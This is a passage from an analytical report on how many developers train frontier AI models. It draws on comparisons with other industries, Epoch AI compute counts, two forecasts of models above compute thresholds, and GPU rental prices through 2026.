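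A bigger problem with the comparison is that transistors became cheap because manufacturers built more expensive factories, and a manufacturer that wanted the newest process could not buy a small version of the factory. An AI developer, by contrast, buys chips that other companies have made cheaper, and it could save money by training a model the same size as last year's. We therefore can't tell from the semiconductor record how far companies dropped out because firms chose to outspend each other, and how far because technology raised the minimum scale. The cost of a transistor may also not have been falling when the last companies dropped out. Communications of the ACM reports a view that it stopped falling below 14 nanometres, or perhaps as early as 22.

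Factory costs and frontier training budgets also grow at different rates. A factory cost that doubles every four years rises by 19 per cent a year. If manufacturers spend a constant share of their revenue on factories, the industry's revenue must grow at the same rate to support the same number of them. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that frontier training budgets have been growing about threefold a year, so they double in under eight months. Revenue or outside funding would have to grow just as fast to keep the number of leading developers constant.

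### Start-ups after Amazon's cloud

Amazon began renting out servers by the hour in 2006. Until then, a new internet company typically had to buy equipment before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, examine how investors in young companies responded. They compare sectors where cloud computing made it much cheaper to start a company with sectors where it made less difference. The comparison removes influences that affected all start-ups alike, such as a general rise in the money available to investors.

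Investors moved towards what Ewens and colleagues call "spray and pray". They put small amounts of money into more start-ups, supervised them less, and were more likely to abandon them. An earlier draft, *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation* (2013), reports that the pattern was strongest where starting up had become cheaper. Many of these investments went to young and unproven teams, and these teams were less likely to get a second round of funding.

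The first investment works like a paid experiment. Suppose it costs X and shows, with probability p, that the company deserves a much larger investment, which then brings the investor a net gain of G. The experiment is worthwhile if

p × G > X

In an invented example, a successful idea pays $20 million (G) and trying an idea costs $2 million (X), so the investor funds only ideas with a chance of success above 10 per cent. If rented servers cut X to $0.5 million, the cut-off falls to 2.5 per cent. If 100 ideas have a 12 per cent chance and another 400 have a 3 per cent chance, the number funded rises from 100 to 500.

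| | First investment of $2 million | First investment of $0.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups that receive it | 100 | 500 |
| Start-ups that go on to a larger investment | 12 | 24 |
| Share abandoned | 88% | 95% |

The number of start-ups rises fivefold, but the number that reach the larger investment only doubles. If the later stage also becomes more expensive, so that G falls to $5 million, the cut-off returns to 10 per cent and the 400 extra start-ups disappear, even though the first investment is still as cheap. AI development could resemble this case, because small trial runs keep getting cheaper while the leading runs get more expensive.

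Ewens and colleagues also find that cheaper experiments shifted investment towards ideas that investors could judge quickly and cheaply, and that complex technologies, where early experiments cost more and reveal less, made up a smaller share of innovation. Training a frontier model has some features of both kinds of project. Scaling laws let a developer predict a larger run's loss from a small run, but a small run reveals much less about whether the team can keep ten thousand chips working together, or whether customers will leave a rival for the finished model.

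In this comparison, the price of renting a server corresponds to the price of compute, newly funded start-ups to followers, and the few companies that raise very large later rounds to frontier developers. The comparison fails mainly because most of these start-ups did not compete on computing power. A photo-sharing service needed enough servers to stay online, but ten times as many would not have made its product better. Start-ups using the cloud also no longer had to buy equipment in advance, so some of the effect came from easier access rather than a lower price. Phone makers also opened their app stores in 2008, which helped many of the same software companies, so it is hard to attribute all of the change to the cloud.

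### Restaurants and newspapers in small and large cities

Two tests of Sutton's theory compare small markets with large ones instead of following a falling price. This is a reasonable substitute because, in his model, a larger market affects the number of firms in the same way as lower upfront costs.

Berry and Waldfogel's *Product Quality and Market Size* (2002) compares two industries in which quality raises different kinds of costs. A better newspaper needs more or better reporters, whose salaries don't depend on how many copies it sells, while a better restaurant meal needs more expensive ingredients and more kitchen work for every customer. Even if a good French restaurant charged only what each meal cost to make, McDonald's would still be cheaper and keep some customers. A good newspaper, however, can match a bad one's price and take its readers. Berry and Waldfogel therefore expected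 large cities to have many more restaurants of every quality, and to have better newspapers but not many more of them.

The data cover daily newspapers in 283 American metropolitan areas and restaurants in 316. The average area had about 3 dailies and 470 restaurants. The following table uses estimates from these data to compare two cities, one with ten times the population of the other.

| | Larger city compared with the smaller one |
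|---|---|
| Number of restaurants | 9.8 times |
| Number of daily newspapers | 3.3 times |
| Effective number of newspapers | 1.7 times |
| Reporters at the newspaper with the most | 3.6 times |
| Pages in the longest newspaper | 1.9 times |

The *effective number* of newspapers gives small ones less weight. It is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares, so two newspapers with half the readers each count as 2, while two with 90 and 10 per cent of readers count as 1.2. Larger cities have more newspapers, but most of the extra ones are small.

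The largest newspaper has at least about a fifth of circulation, even in the biggest metropolitan areas. When Berry and Waldfogel exclude suburban papers and count only the major dailies of the 25 largest cities, the largest paper in each city has about half of the circulation or more. Only New York had as many as three major dailies.

Newspapers in larger cities were also better by most measures. They won more Pulitzer Prizes per reporter between 1980 and 1999, even excluding the largest tenth of metropolitan areas. Berry and Waldfogel left out the prize for breaking news because it tended to go to the newspaper closest to a disaster that year.

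Restaurants filled the whole range of quality. The Mobil guide used the same criteria across the country, so its star ratings work like a fixed threshold. It gave four or five stars to 131 restaurants in the sample, 31 of them in New York, and 87 per cent of areas had none. Larger cities had more of these restaurants per person. If a chain such as California Pizza Kitchen is equally good everywhere, it should rank lower where more restaurants are better. Chains did rank lower in larger cities, on lists of the most popular restaurants in twenty American markets. A developer that kept releasing models of the same quality would slip down the rankings in the same way.

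In the comparison with AI, reporters correspond to spending on compute, the big-city daily to a frontier developer, and the suburban daily to a follower. Eight of the New York region's eighteen dailies in 2001 had at least a tenth of the circulation of *The New York Times*, so all eight would be at the relative frontier under the usual tenfold rule. But five of them served Westchester, Long Island or parts of New Jersey, and hardly competed with the *Times* for readers in Manhattan. Applying a tenfold rule to training compute could likewise count a developer that sells only to its own government as a rival to OpenAI.

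Distance protected those five newspapers, but it can't protect most AI developers, because their customers can reach any model over the internet. Distance may explain even more of the growth in restaurants, since a bigger city has more neighbourhoods, each with its own places to eat. Berry and Waldfogel discuss this possibility and think it can't be the whole explanation, because the best restaurants become more common per person. Still, the possible role of distance makes the proportional growth in restaurants a poor guide to a worldwide market.

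Their evidence that rivalry drives spending on newspapers is also weaker than their evidence on the number of newspapers. Even a newspaper with no competitor might hire more reporters in a large city, because a better paper attracts more readers there. Advertisers may also prefer the newspaper with the most readers, which would concentrate the market even if newspapers didn't compete on quality.

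### Supermarkets, corner shops and barbers

Food retailing has more than one or two leaders in each market. In *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?*, Ellickson (2007) used the locations of stores and warehouses to divide nearly all of the United States into 51 markets, and took each chain's sales from a census of stores. Four to six chains made most of the sales in each market, regardless of its size. Larger markets had more firms in total, but the additional firms ran low-quality stores outside this leading group.

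Supermarkets compete by stocking more products, which requires bigger stores and more elaborate warehouses and delivery systems. When a market grows, the chains spend the extra revenue on all of this, and a newcomer has to match them. *Entry in supermarkets and retail* (Schrimpf, 2024) describes Ellickson's version of Sutton's model, in which firms need land to enter and more land to offer greater variety.

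Ellickson compared supermarkets with barber shops and beauty salons, where spending more upfront does little to attract customers. In those trades, each firm's share of the market fell as the market grew. This makes it less likely that large cities favour large companies in every kind of business.

For AI, land and warehouses correspond to compute, the leading chains to frontier developers, and the small shops to followers. The results then closely resemble a growing number of developers above a low fixed threshold and a constant number at the relative frontier. The comparison is again weakest on location. A corner shop with a poor selection keeps its customers because it is nearby, so AI might support fewer small firms than food retailing does. Ellickson's study supports the prediction that the number of leading firms stays roughly constant as the market grows, but that number could differ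 from the four to six found in grocery retailing.

### Spending that attracts customers

One explanation might cover all of these cases. Cheap inputs multiply firms where a minimum scale is enough to compete, and fail to do so where customers reward being the best. Most of the record fits:

| Industry | What changed | Does a larger upfront outlay attract customers? | Leading firms | Other firms |
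|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic chips | Cheaper transistors | Yes | Fell to three | Many remain on older processes or rent factories |
| Internet start-ups | Cheap rented servers | Rarely | Not counted | Many more |
| Restaurants | Larger cities | Only a little | No dominant firm | Grow in proportion to population |
| Newspapers | Larger cities | Yes | One to three major dailies | More suburban dailies |
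| Supermarkets | Larger markets | Yes | Four to six | More low-quality stores |
| Barbers and salons | Larger markets | Only a little | No dominant firm | More |

Diners travel a long way and pay high prices to eat at the best restaurants, but the number of restaurants still grows with the city, because better food costs more per meal and the best restaurants can't afford to sell it at McDonald's prices. Demand for quality therefore doesn't fully explain why a cheap input fails to add leading firms. Firms must also buy that quality mainly with money they spend before the first sale, as they do when they train a model. Long reasoning at the time of use raises the cost of each answer instead, which is why Ord thought it might leave more room for smaller companies.

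Explanations of this kind are also easy to fit to a known outcome. If the number of leading chip manufacturers had risen, someone could have argued that customers were satisfied with any adequate chip. The newspaper and restaurant study is more convincing because Berry and Waldfogel chose the industries for their cost structures and derived the expected pattern from theory. Ellickson's barber shops provide a similar comparison. The semiconductor record has no comparison group, and the study of start-ups covers only the first stage of entry, so neither tests the explanation nearly as well.

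In the three concentrated industries, the firms outside the leading group survived because they had some protection from the leaders. Suburban newspapers and corner shops were close to their customers, and manufacturers on older processes sold chips that were good enough for the purpose. AI developers can rely mostly on selling models that are good enough. A smaller developer can also find protection by serving a language that the leaders serve badly or a government that wants a domestic supplier. As compute gets cheaper, the number of developers that remain above a fixed threshold will depend on how many customers have such needs, and on whether those customers want a newly trained model or are happy with an adapted open-weight one.

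## Counts and forecasts of frontier models and developers

Since 2020, the number of AI models above fixed compute thresholds has risen steeply, while the number close in compute to the largest training run has fluctuated without a clear trend. Most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI's database of *notable* models. To qualify, a model must have advanced the state of the art, received over 1,000 citations, cost more than $1 million to train, reached a million monthly users or had clear historical importance. The database lists models, so the number of developers has to be worked out separately.

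### Models since 2020

Kumar and Manning took these figures from the database:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 FLOP, running total | 2 | 9 | 29 | 54 |
| Above 10^24 FLOP, running total | 0 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Above 10^25 FLOP, running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Within ten times of the largest run, new that year | 7 | 19 | 16 | 11 |

The last row evidently compares each model with the largest run at the time of its release. In 2021, only seven new models passed 10^23 FLOP and the year's largest run exceeded 10^24, so 19 models can't have used at least a tenth of the compute of December's record run. Most of them were close to GPT-3, which had held the record since 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Narrowing the range to a factor of about three gives steadier but very small counts of 3, 4, 5 and 5 models.

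The number of models above fixed compute thresholds kept rising after 2023. Epoch AI had found 24 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, 30 by April 2025, and 33 in its latest list, from mid-2025. Its *Data on AI Models* puts the rate during 2024 at roughly two a month. Above 10^23 FLOP, its *Large-Scale AI Models* counted 127 models by 2024 and another 94 that were probably above the threshold. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put that total at 324 or more by May 2025. The first model in Epoch AI's database above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025.

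Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses Epoch AI's data to count "frontier models" by year: 30 in 2022, 121 in 2023, 168 in 2024, 164 in 2025 and 23 in 2026 up to July. These numbers are far too high for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is probably 10^23 FLOP, because the total up to 2024 is close to Epoch AI's count of 324 models above that level. If so, the number of new models a year at this low threshold stopped growing in 2025. The drop in 2026 is harder to believe, because seven months at 2025's pace would have produced about 95 models and the database often takes months to add new ones.

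### From models to developers

The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP came from twelve developers. The table shows when each developer first passed the threshold and its largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure.

| Developer | First model above 10^25 FLOP | Models by mid-2025 | Largest estimate, in 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, 2023 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 2023 | 6 | 5.0 |
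| Inflection AI | Inflection-2, 2023 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, 2024 | 5 | 15 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 2 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok-2, 2024 | 2 | 46 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large, 2024 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4, 2024 | 2 | 3.6 |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro, 2024 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B, 2024 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Saudi Aramco | Metabrain, 2024 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra, 2025 | 1 | 1.1 |

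Three developers had passed the threshold by the end of 2023, eleven by the end of 2024 and twelve by mid-2025. Eight developers entered in 2024, a year with 17 new models, but only Huawei entered in the first half of 2025, when there were 12 new models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic developed 19 of the 33 models.

A running total also includes organisations that have stopped training frontier models. Inflection AI released its last model on the list in March 2024, the month Microsoft hired most of its staff. Only six of the twelve developers had a new model on the list in the first half of 2025, and one of those models, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. Half a year is a short time, so the other six may have been between large training runs.

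When a larger company absorbs a developer, the number of developers doesn't always fall. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* now classifies SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, as a developer within a larger company, like Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, and it still counts as one developer.

At the relative frontier, the number of developers fell sharply in early 2025. The largest known run at the end of 2024 was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the cut-off was a tenth of that, 5 × 10^24. Every developer in the table that had entered by then was above it, as was Alibaba, whose Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That makes eleven developers, excluding Inflection AI. Grok-3 then raised the cut-off to 4.6 × 10^25, and by mid-2025 only xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had a model above it. Epoch AI tracks the same five as the leading developers in late 2026.

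A newcomer that had first passed 10^25 FLOP six months earlier cut the number of developers at the relative frontier by more than half, while the number above the fixed threshold rose by one. The figure of five is uncertain. Google qualifies with a 2023 model, because the estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro is below the cut-off and Google's newer models have no numerical estimates. Meta qualifies with a preliminary figure for Behemoth.

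### What the lists leave out

The roster stops in mid-2025 because outsiders can no longer estimate the training compute of most leading models. Developers have published too little about closed models from 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The largest known training run is still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders don't know whether the record continued to grow fivefold a year. If it did, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, and every model in the table would be outside the relative frontier.

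Even the older figures are rough. Epoch AI labels its estimates by confidence, and the true value can differ by a factor of 3 for the most confident estimates, 10 for the middle group and 30 for the most speculative. When a developer discloses nothing useful, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the true figure, which wrongly placed the model above the threshold.

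Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by a factor of about six. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), which drew on a later version of Epoch AI's database, puts it at 3.8 × 10^26. The first estimate is below 10^26 FLOP and the second is well above it.

Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate, and Epoch AI included them because of their quality and their developers' resources. All eight belong to OpenAI or Google, so removing them would leave 25 models but the same twelve developers. However, Inflection AI, Aramco and Huawei are on the list only because of runs estimated at 1.0 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and estimates a fifth lower would remove all three. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes were below the threshold but can't rule out, and some of these might add a developer.

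Small models are missing for a different reason, which is that many do not qualify as notable. Of the 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, only 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. The database covers models near the frontier much better, because a very large run usually qualifies on cost alone. As the frontier advances, however, a run of 10^25 FLOP becomes ordinary, and newcomers at that level are increasingly likely to go unrecorded. Counts at a fixed threshold therefore tend to understate entry more each year.

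The search may also miss some developers. Epoch AI reviewed every recent release from seven companies known to have enough hardware and found others mainly through test leaderboards and popular downloads. A company that trained a large model for its own use and published no scores could easily escape notice.

### Open-weight models and sellers of access

A developer can be further behind in compute than in capability. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, a developer at the edge of the relative frontier, with a tenth of the leader's compute, is about 17 months behind in compute. A lag of six to seven months would correspond to a compute gap of only 2.2 to 2.6 times.

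Z.ai's compute gap was probably much larger than that, since it spent less than a fifteenth as much as OpenAI on final training runs, according to the most recent figures for both. Better algorithms and distillation may have made up the difference, or Z.ai may have increased its spending since. The lag also covers only one field. Because it measures only the best open-weight model, it shows how soon the first follower reaches a given level, but not how many others are close behind.

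Counts of firms that sell access to models are much higher than counts of firms that train them. By the end of 2025, 90 companies hosted models on OpenRouter, the marketplace that Demirer and colleagues studied, while only twelve developers were listed as having trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Hosts need chips and customers, but they can download models instead of training them.

Sales have also become less concentrated. Du estimates that OpenAI's share of the market for model access fell from 65 per cent in early 2023 to 34 per cent in early 2026. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of firms' squared percentage shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086, so the effective number of firms (the measure used earlier for newspapers) rose from 2.2 to 4.8. The market would still count as highly concentrated under the American antitrust agencies' current cut-off, which Akimitsu notes they lowered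 from 2,500 to 1,800 in 2023. Du calls the later figure moderately concentrated because Du uses the old cut-off.

Akimitsu's own estimate of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, based on OpenRouter usage in July 2026, is about 1,150, equivalent to a market of 8.7 equal-sized firms. The whole market is probably more concentrated, because OpenRouter's customers are software developers who can easily switch between models, and its data exclude everyone who uses ChatGPT directly.

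Some developers with large market shares are not on the list of large trainers. Du estimates that DeepSeek went from nothing to 13 per cent of the market within 18 months, yet its V3 model was trained with only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek would therefore count as a frontier developer by market share but not by training runs above that threshold.

Akimitsu also calculates a concentration index of about 490 for the organisations that released models in 2025, equivalent to about 20 developers of equal size. For the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, the index is about 1,370, equivalent to 7.3 developers. Counting only these larger models makes the field look considerably more concentrated, even though both figures give small and large training runs the same weight.

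### A forecast from a budget of compute

Kumar and Manning published a forecast in April 2025 that starts from the total amount of computation available for AI. It works as follows:

1. *Project total compute.* Training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a forecast by Romeo Dean for the *AI 2027* scenario had compute for all AI work growing 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning give Dean's figure three times the weight, which yields about 4.1.
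2. *Split off training.* Released models get 40 per cent of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.
3. *Set the largest run.* The forecast draws a *largest-model share*, the fraction of the year's training compute that goes to the largest model, at random from between 5 and 50 per cent.
4. *Divide the compute by size.* Models no larger than a fraction m of the largest run receive a fraction m^k of the compute, with k between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest run get 90 per cent, those between a tenth and a hundredth get 9 per cent, and so on.
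5. *Fill each range with models.* The program draws models of random size until it has used up the compute for that range, and then counts those above each threshold.

Repeating this 1,000 times gives a spread of outcomes. The medians are:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, running total | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, running total | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
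| Within ten times of the largest run, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The 90 per cent intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The interval for the relative frontier in 2028 is 7 to 35 models.

The steady 14 to 16 might look like evidence that growing supply leaves the relative frontier alone, but the method practically guarantees it. Let T be the year's training compute and s the largest-model share, so the largest run uses s × T. With k at 1, models within a factor of ten of it share 0.9 × T. Their typical size is about 0.32 of the largest run, the geometric middle of the range. Their number is then

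0.9 × T ÷ (0.32 × s × T) = 2.8 ÷ s

T cancels out, so the number of models depends only on s, and a hundred times as much compute would give the same number. The formula gives 56 models when s is 5 per cent and about 6 when it is 50 per cent. At about 16 per cent, the middle of the forecast's range, it gives 18, which is fairly close to the simulated figure.

The share of training compute used by the largest model also limits how many developers can train at that scale. If the largest run uses half of a year's training compute, at most two developers can train a model that large that year, and if it uses 5 per cent, at most twenty can. The actual number may be lower, because one company could train several of these models or many small developers could use the remaining compute.

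Kumar and Manning's forecast shows new developers entering partly because they assume it. When they reproduce the years up to 2023, they sample the share evenly from the whole range. For 2025 to 2028 they favour low values because they expect more developers to train at the largest scales, citing xAI, Inflection AI and Mistral as examples. Inflection AI had dropped out by that time. If they had sampled evenly for 2025 to 2028 as well, the medians for the end of 2028 would be 137 and 68 instead of 165 and 81, so the assumption raises them by about a fifth.

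The record gives little support for a fall in the largest model's share of compute. In the years the paper uses, that share was 46 per cent in 2020, 15 per cent in 2022, about 37 per cent in 2023 and about 10 per cent in 2024, though the 2024 data were incomplete. A rough calculation from Epoch AI's list for the first half of 2025 puts Grok-3 at 56 per cent of the compute of the models with an estimate, or about 40 per cent if the higher figure for GPT-4.5 is right. Including the five models without estimates would lower this further, though probably not to 16 per cent unless they were enormous.

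When k is 1, each tenfold range of training compute contains about the same number of new models, roughly 15 a year at the median, because each lower range gets a tenth of the total compute and its models each use a tenth as much. The number of new models above a fixed threshold is therefore about 15 times the number of tenfold steps between the threshold and the year's largest training run. If the largest run grows about fourfold a year, the number of steps rises by 0.6 a year, so each year adds about nine more models than the year before. The median forecasts for models above 10^26 FLOP imply annual additions of 7, 17, 23 and 34, roughly in line with this estimate. The smallest increase, from 17 to 23, comes in 2027, when the assumed training share drops to 30 per cent.

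In this forecast, more compute produces more models above a fixed threshold only because the distribution of training run sizes below the largest run is assumed to stay the same. The counts would be lower if leading developers used most of the new compute for experiments or serving customers, or if smaller developers adapted open-weight models instead of training their own.

Kumar and Manning test the method by reproducing the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every observed value falls within the 90 per cent interval. This is a weak test because they fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023. The intervals are also wide. For models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2021, the interval was 5 to 34, with a median of 9, and the observed count was 19.

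The result is also sensitive to how much compute goes to small models. Setting k between 0.5 and 0.7, which might correct for the small models missing from the database, raises the median forecast of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 from 165 to 359.

### A forecast from a number of models

Epoch AI's May 2025 forecast uses much of the same data but starts from the size of the largest run and the number of models. Three of its six inputs determine the size of the largest run: investment in its hardware, computing speed per dollar, and the run's duration. The other three are the number of notable models a year, the number within a factor of ten of the largest run, and the historical distribution of run sizes. The program adjusts that distribution until it contains the chosen number of models near the largest run, draws the year's models from it, and counts how many pass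 each threshold.

Epoch AI varies investment and the two numbers of models to make three scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models a year in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
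| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The figures of 3, 11 and 56 models near the largest run are assumptions. The conservative scenario (3 models) uses the median of past years. The median scenario (11) extends the 11 per cent annual growth since 2010, although Epoch AI describes that trend as weak. The aggressive scenario (56) assumes that 18 per cent of all notable models are near the frontier, a figure chosen mainly to match an earlier forecast by Epoch AI staff. None of the three scenarios bases its number on the supply of compute or the economics of entry.

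The aggressive scenario looks doubtful because of the resources it would need. Training alone would take about 700 gigawatts in 2030, as much as the highest outside estimate of demand for all AI data centres, and the hardware would be worth up to $13 trillion. Epoch AI calls this plausible but unlikely. The median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts, roughly half of what Epoch AI expects AI to use worldwide. In that scenario, the largest training run uses about 20 per cent of all training compute, near the middle of Kumar and Manning's range for the largest model's share.

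Epoch AI also tested a simplified version of its method on past data. Using data up to 2022, its forecasts of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of five across four high thresholds. Using data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. This is a better test than reproducing the years used for fitting, but it doesn't test the investment input, which the simplified version replaces with the past trend in training compute.

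Much of the apparent disagreement between 81 models and 235 comes from the dates, since Kumar and Manning stop at the end of 2028 and Epoch AI's figure is for the start of 2030. At matching dates, the medians above 10^26 FLOP are closer:

| | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 | about 30 |
| End of 2027 | 47 | 80 |

Kumar and Manning's forecast and Epoch AI's still diverge, mainly because they treat models well below the largest training run differently. Kumar and Manning's budget allows about 15 models a year in each tenfold range of training compute. In Epoch AI's forecast, the total number of models grows by 18 per cent a year whatever the budget, and most of the additional models are far from the frontier. By the late 2020s, a model can exceed 10^26 FLOP and still be far from the frontier, so these additional models raise the count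 above that threshold. Epoch AI's median scenario therefore has more models above 10^26 FLOP than Kumar and Manning's forecast, but fewer near the largest run. Epoch AI's largest run also grows slightly faster, by a factor of 4.6 a year.

Epoch AI's own scenarios differ for a similar reason. In its sensitivity tests, the number of models near the largest run strongly affects the count above 10^26 FLOP at first but hardly matters by 2030. The total number of models and the distribution of their sizes matter throughout, and investment matters less than either. The count at the relative frontier behaves differently because the forecaster chooses that number.

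### The forecasts at the end of 2026

The available counts are consistent with the forecasts at the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast 32 to 64 models by the end of 2025, and the list of models had reached 33 by the middle of that year. At two new models a month, it would have reached about 45 by the end of the year, which was their median forecast. They forecast 51 to 119 models by the end of 2026, but no list is complete enough to check that forecast.

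Far fewer known models exceed 10^26 FLOP than were forecast. Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 are estimated to be above that level, as is GPT-4.5 if the higher figure is right. That total of three or four is well below the median forecasts of 24 and about 30, and below the 10 in Epoch AI's conservative scenario. Kumar and Manning's median forecast also included two models above 10^27 FLOP by now, but the largest known run is half that size.

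Secrecy could explain all of this. A training run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 520,000 H100s running for ninety days at a quarter of their peak speed. OpenAI probably had more than three times that capacity at the end of 2025. Several developers could therefore have completed many training runs above 10^26 FLOP without disclosing them.

The other possibility is that developers chose smaller runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says GPT-4.5's disappointing reception added to doubts about ever larger initial training runs, though it argues that the race to scale them up isn't over. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Both forecasts assume that the largest run keeps growing at close to its old rate. If the largest run stopped growing for a year or more while followers' runs kept growing, the number of developers at the relative frontier could have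 risen above five, even as the number of models above 10^26 FLOP fell short of the forecasts.

Neither forecast covers the number of developers, which Epoch AI lists as future work, but the roster suggests that the range could be wide. Developers would have to release 132 more models above 10^25 FLOP to get from 33 to the 165 that Kumar and Manning expect by the end of 2028. If new developers appeared at the 2024 rate of eight for every 17 models, there would be about 74 developers above the threshold. At the early 2025 rate of one for every twelve, there would be 23. Both figures include organisations that have since stopped training.

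## Who obtained the new capacity, 2022 to 2026

An organisation needs AI chips to be counted as a developer either above a fixed threshold or at the relative frontier. The world's supply of these chips has grown about threefold a year since 2022, so who obtained them is a rough test of whether new supply reaches newcomers. The test is rough because demand also grew quickly and sellers did not choose customers by price alone.

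### Three years of rental prices

Capacity grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022 (90 per cent interval 2.7 to 4.1), according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. Over three years that compounds to about 36-fold, with a range of 20- to 69-fold. Capacity roughly tripled in 2025, bringing cumulative sales to about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* derives such figures mainly from chip companies' revenue, prices and shipments. Most of its intervals span a factor of about two, and it doesn't subtract retired chips.

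The price of renting a chip fell for more than two years and then rose. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, surveys over a hundred buyers and sellers every month. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives these prices for one H100 for one hour, with each range covering the middle half of the market:

| Period | One-year contract | On demand |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | no figure |
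| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | no figure |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | sold out |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | sold out |

The midpoint of the one-year price range fell 44 per cent, from $3.05 during the 2023 shortage to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose 41 per cent in six months. A Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, also published in Hindustan Times as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, quotes SemiAnalysis as saying that the price rose 60 per cent over the year. That would put it at about $2.70, close to what customers paid for the same chip in 2023, when it was new.

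### Why more supply did not make chips cheaper

H100 rents rose, although before late 2025 most people in the industry had expected them to keep falling as Nvidia delivered its newer Blackwell chips, which compute more cheaply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise to growing demand. Companies began to run AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps and use far more computation than a chatbot. Image and video generation and the use of open-weight models also grew rapidly, and laboratories raised new money to spend on chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about a quarter later.

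By a rough calculation, demand for chips at an unchanged price grew 1.9- to 2.3-fold between October 2025 and March 2026. The stock of chips, growing 3.3-fold a year, grew about 1.6-fold in those five months, while the one-year price rose by 38 per cent, which on its own should have put some buyers off. The estimate assumes that buyers took up all the chips and that the price elasticity was between 0.5 and 1. It is plausible, since The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) reports that customers' use of OpenAI's models through its API grew 2.5-fold between October and the end of March.

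Supply may also have grown more slowly than usual in those months. Prices for some memory chips rose to four or five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than the added cost. Some cloud companies then postponed or canceled planned installations.

Suppliers also could not react quickly. Epoch AI estimates that a company buying up to $1 billion of chips waits about half a year for them, a new data centre takes one to two years, and a new factory for leading-edge chips takes four to five. The capacity that came into use in early 2026 therefore resulted from decisions made in 2024 and 2025.

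We can infer little from the 2026 price rise about what a fall in price would do. The leading developers' ability to pay rose along with supply, so their purchases don't show how they would behave if supply alone grew. We also can't conclude from small developers' difficulties in 2026 that extra supply is useless to them, because they would probably have got even less compute if there had been fewer chips.

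Rental prices fell during 2024 as many new developers entered, but the fall may not have caused their entry. The midpoint of the one-year range dropped by 29 per cent between the first and last quarters, and eight of the twelve developers known to have trained above 10^25 FLOP first did so that year. However, a developer that released a model in mid-2024 had usually arranged its chips well before, at 2023 prices. Meta and Nvidia, two of the eight, own chips and depend little on the rental price. Lower rents may have helped some of the others, but investors' enthusiasm for AI after ChatGPT could explain their entry just as well.

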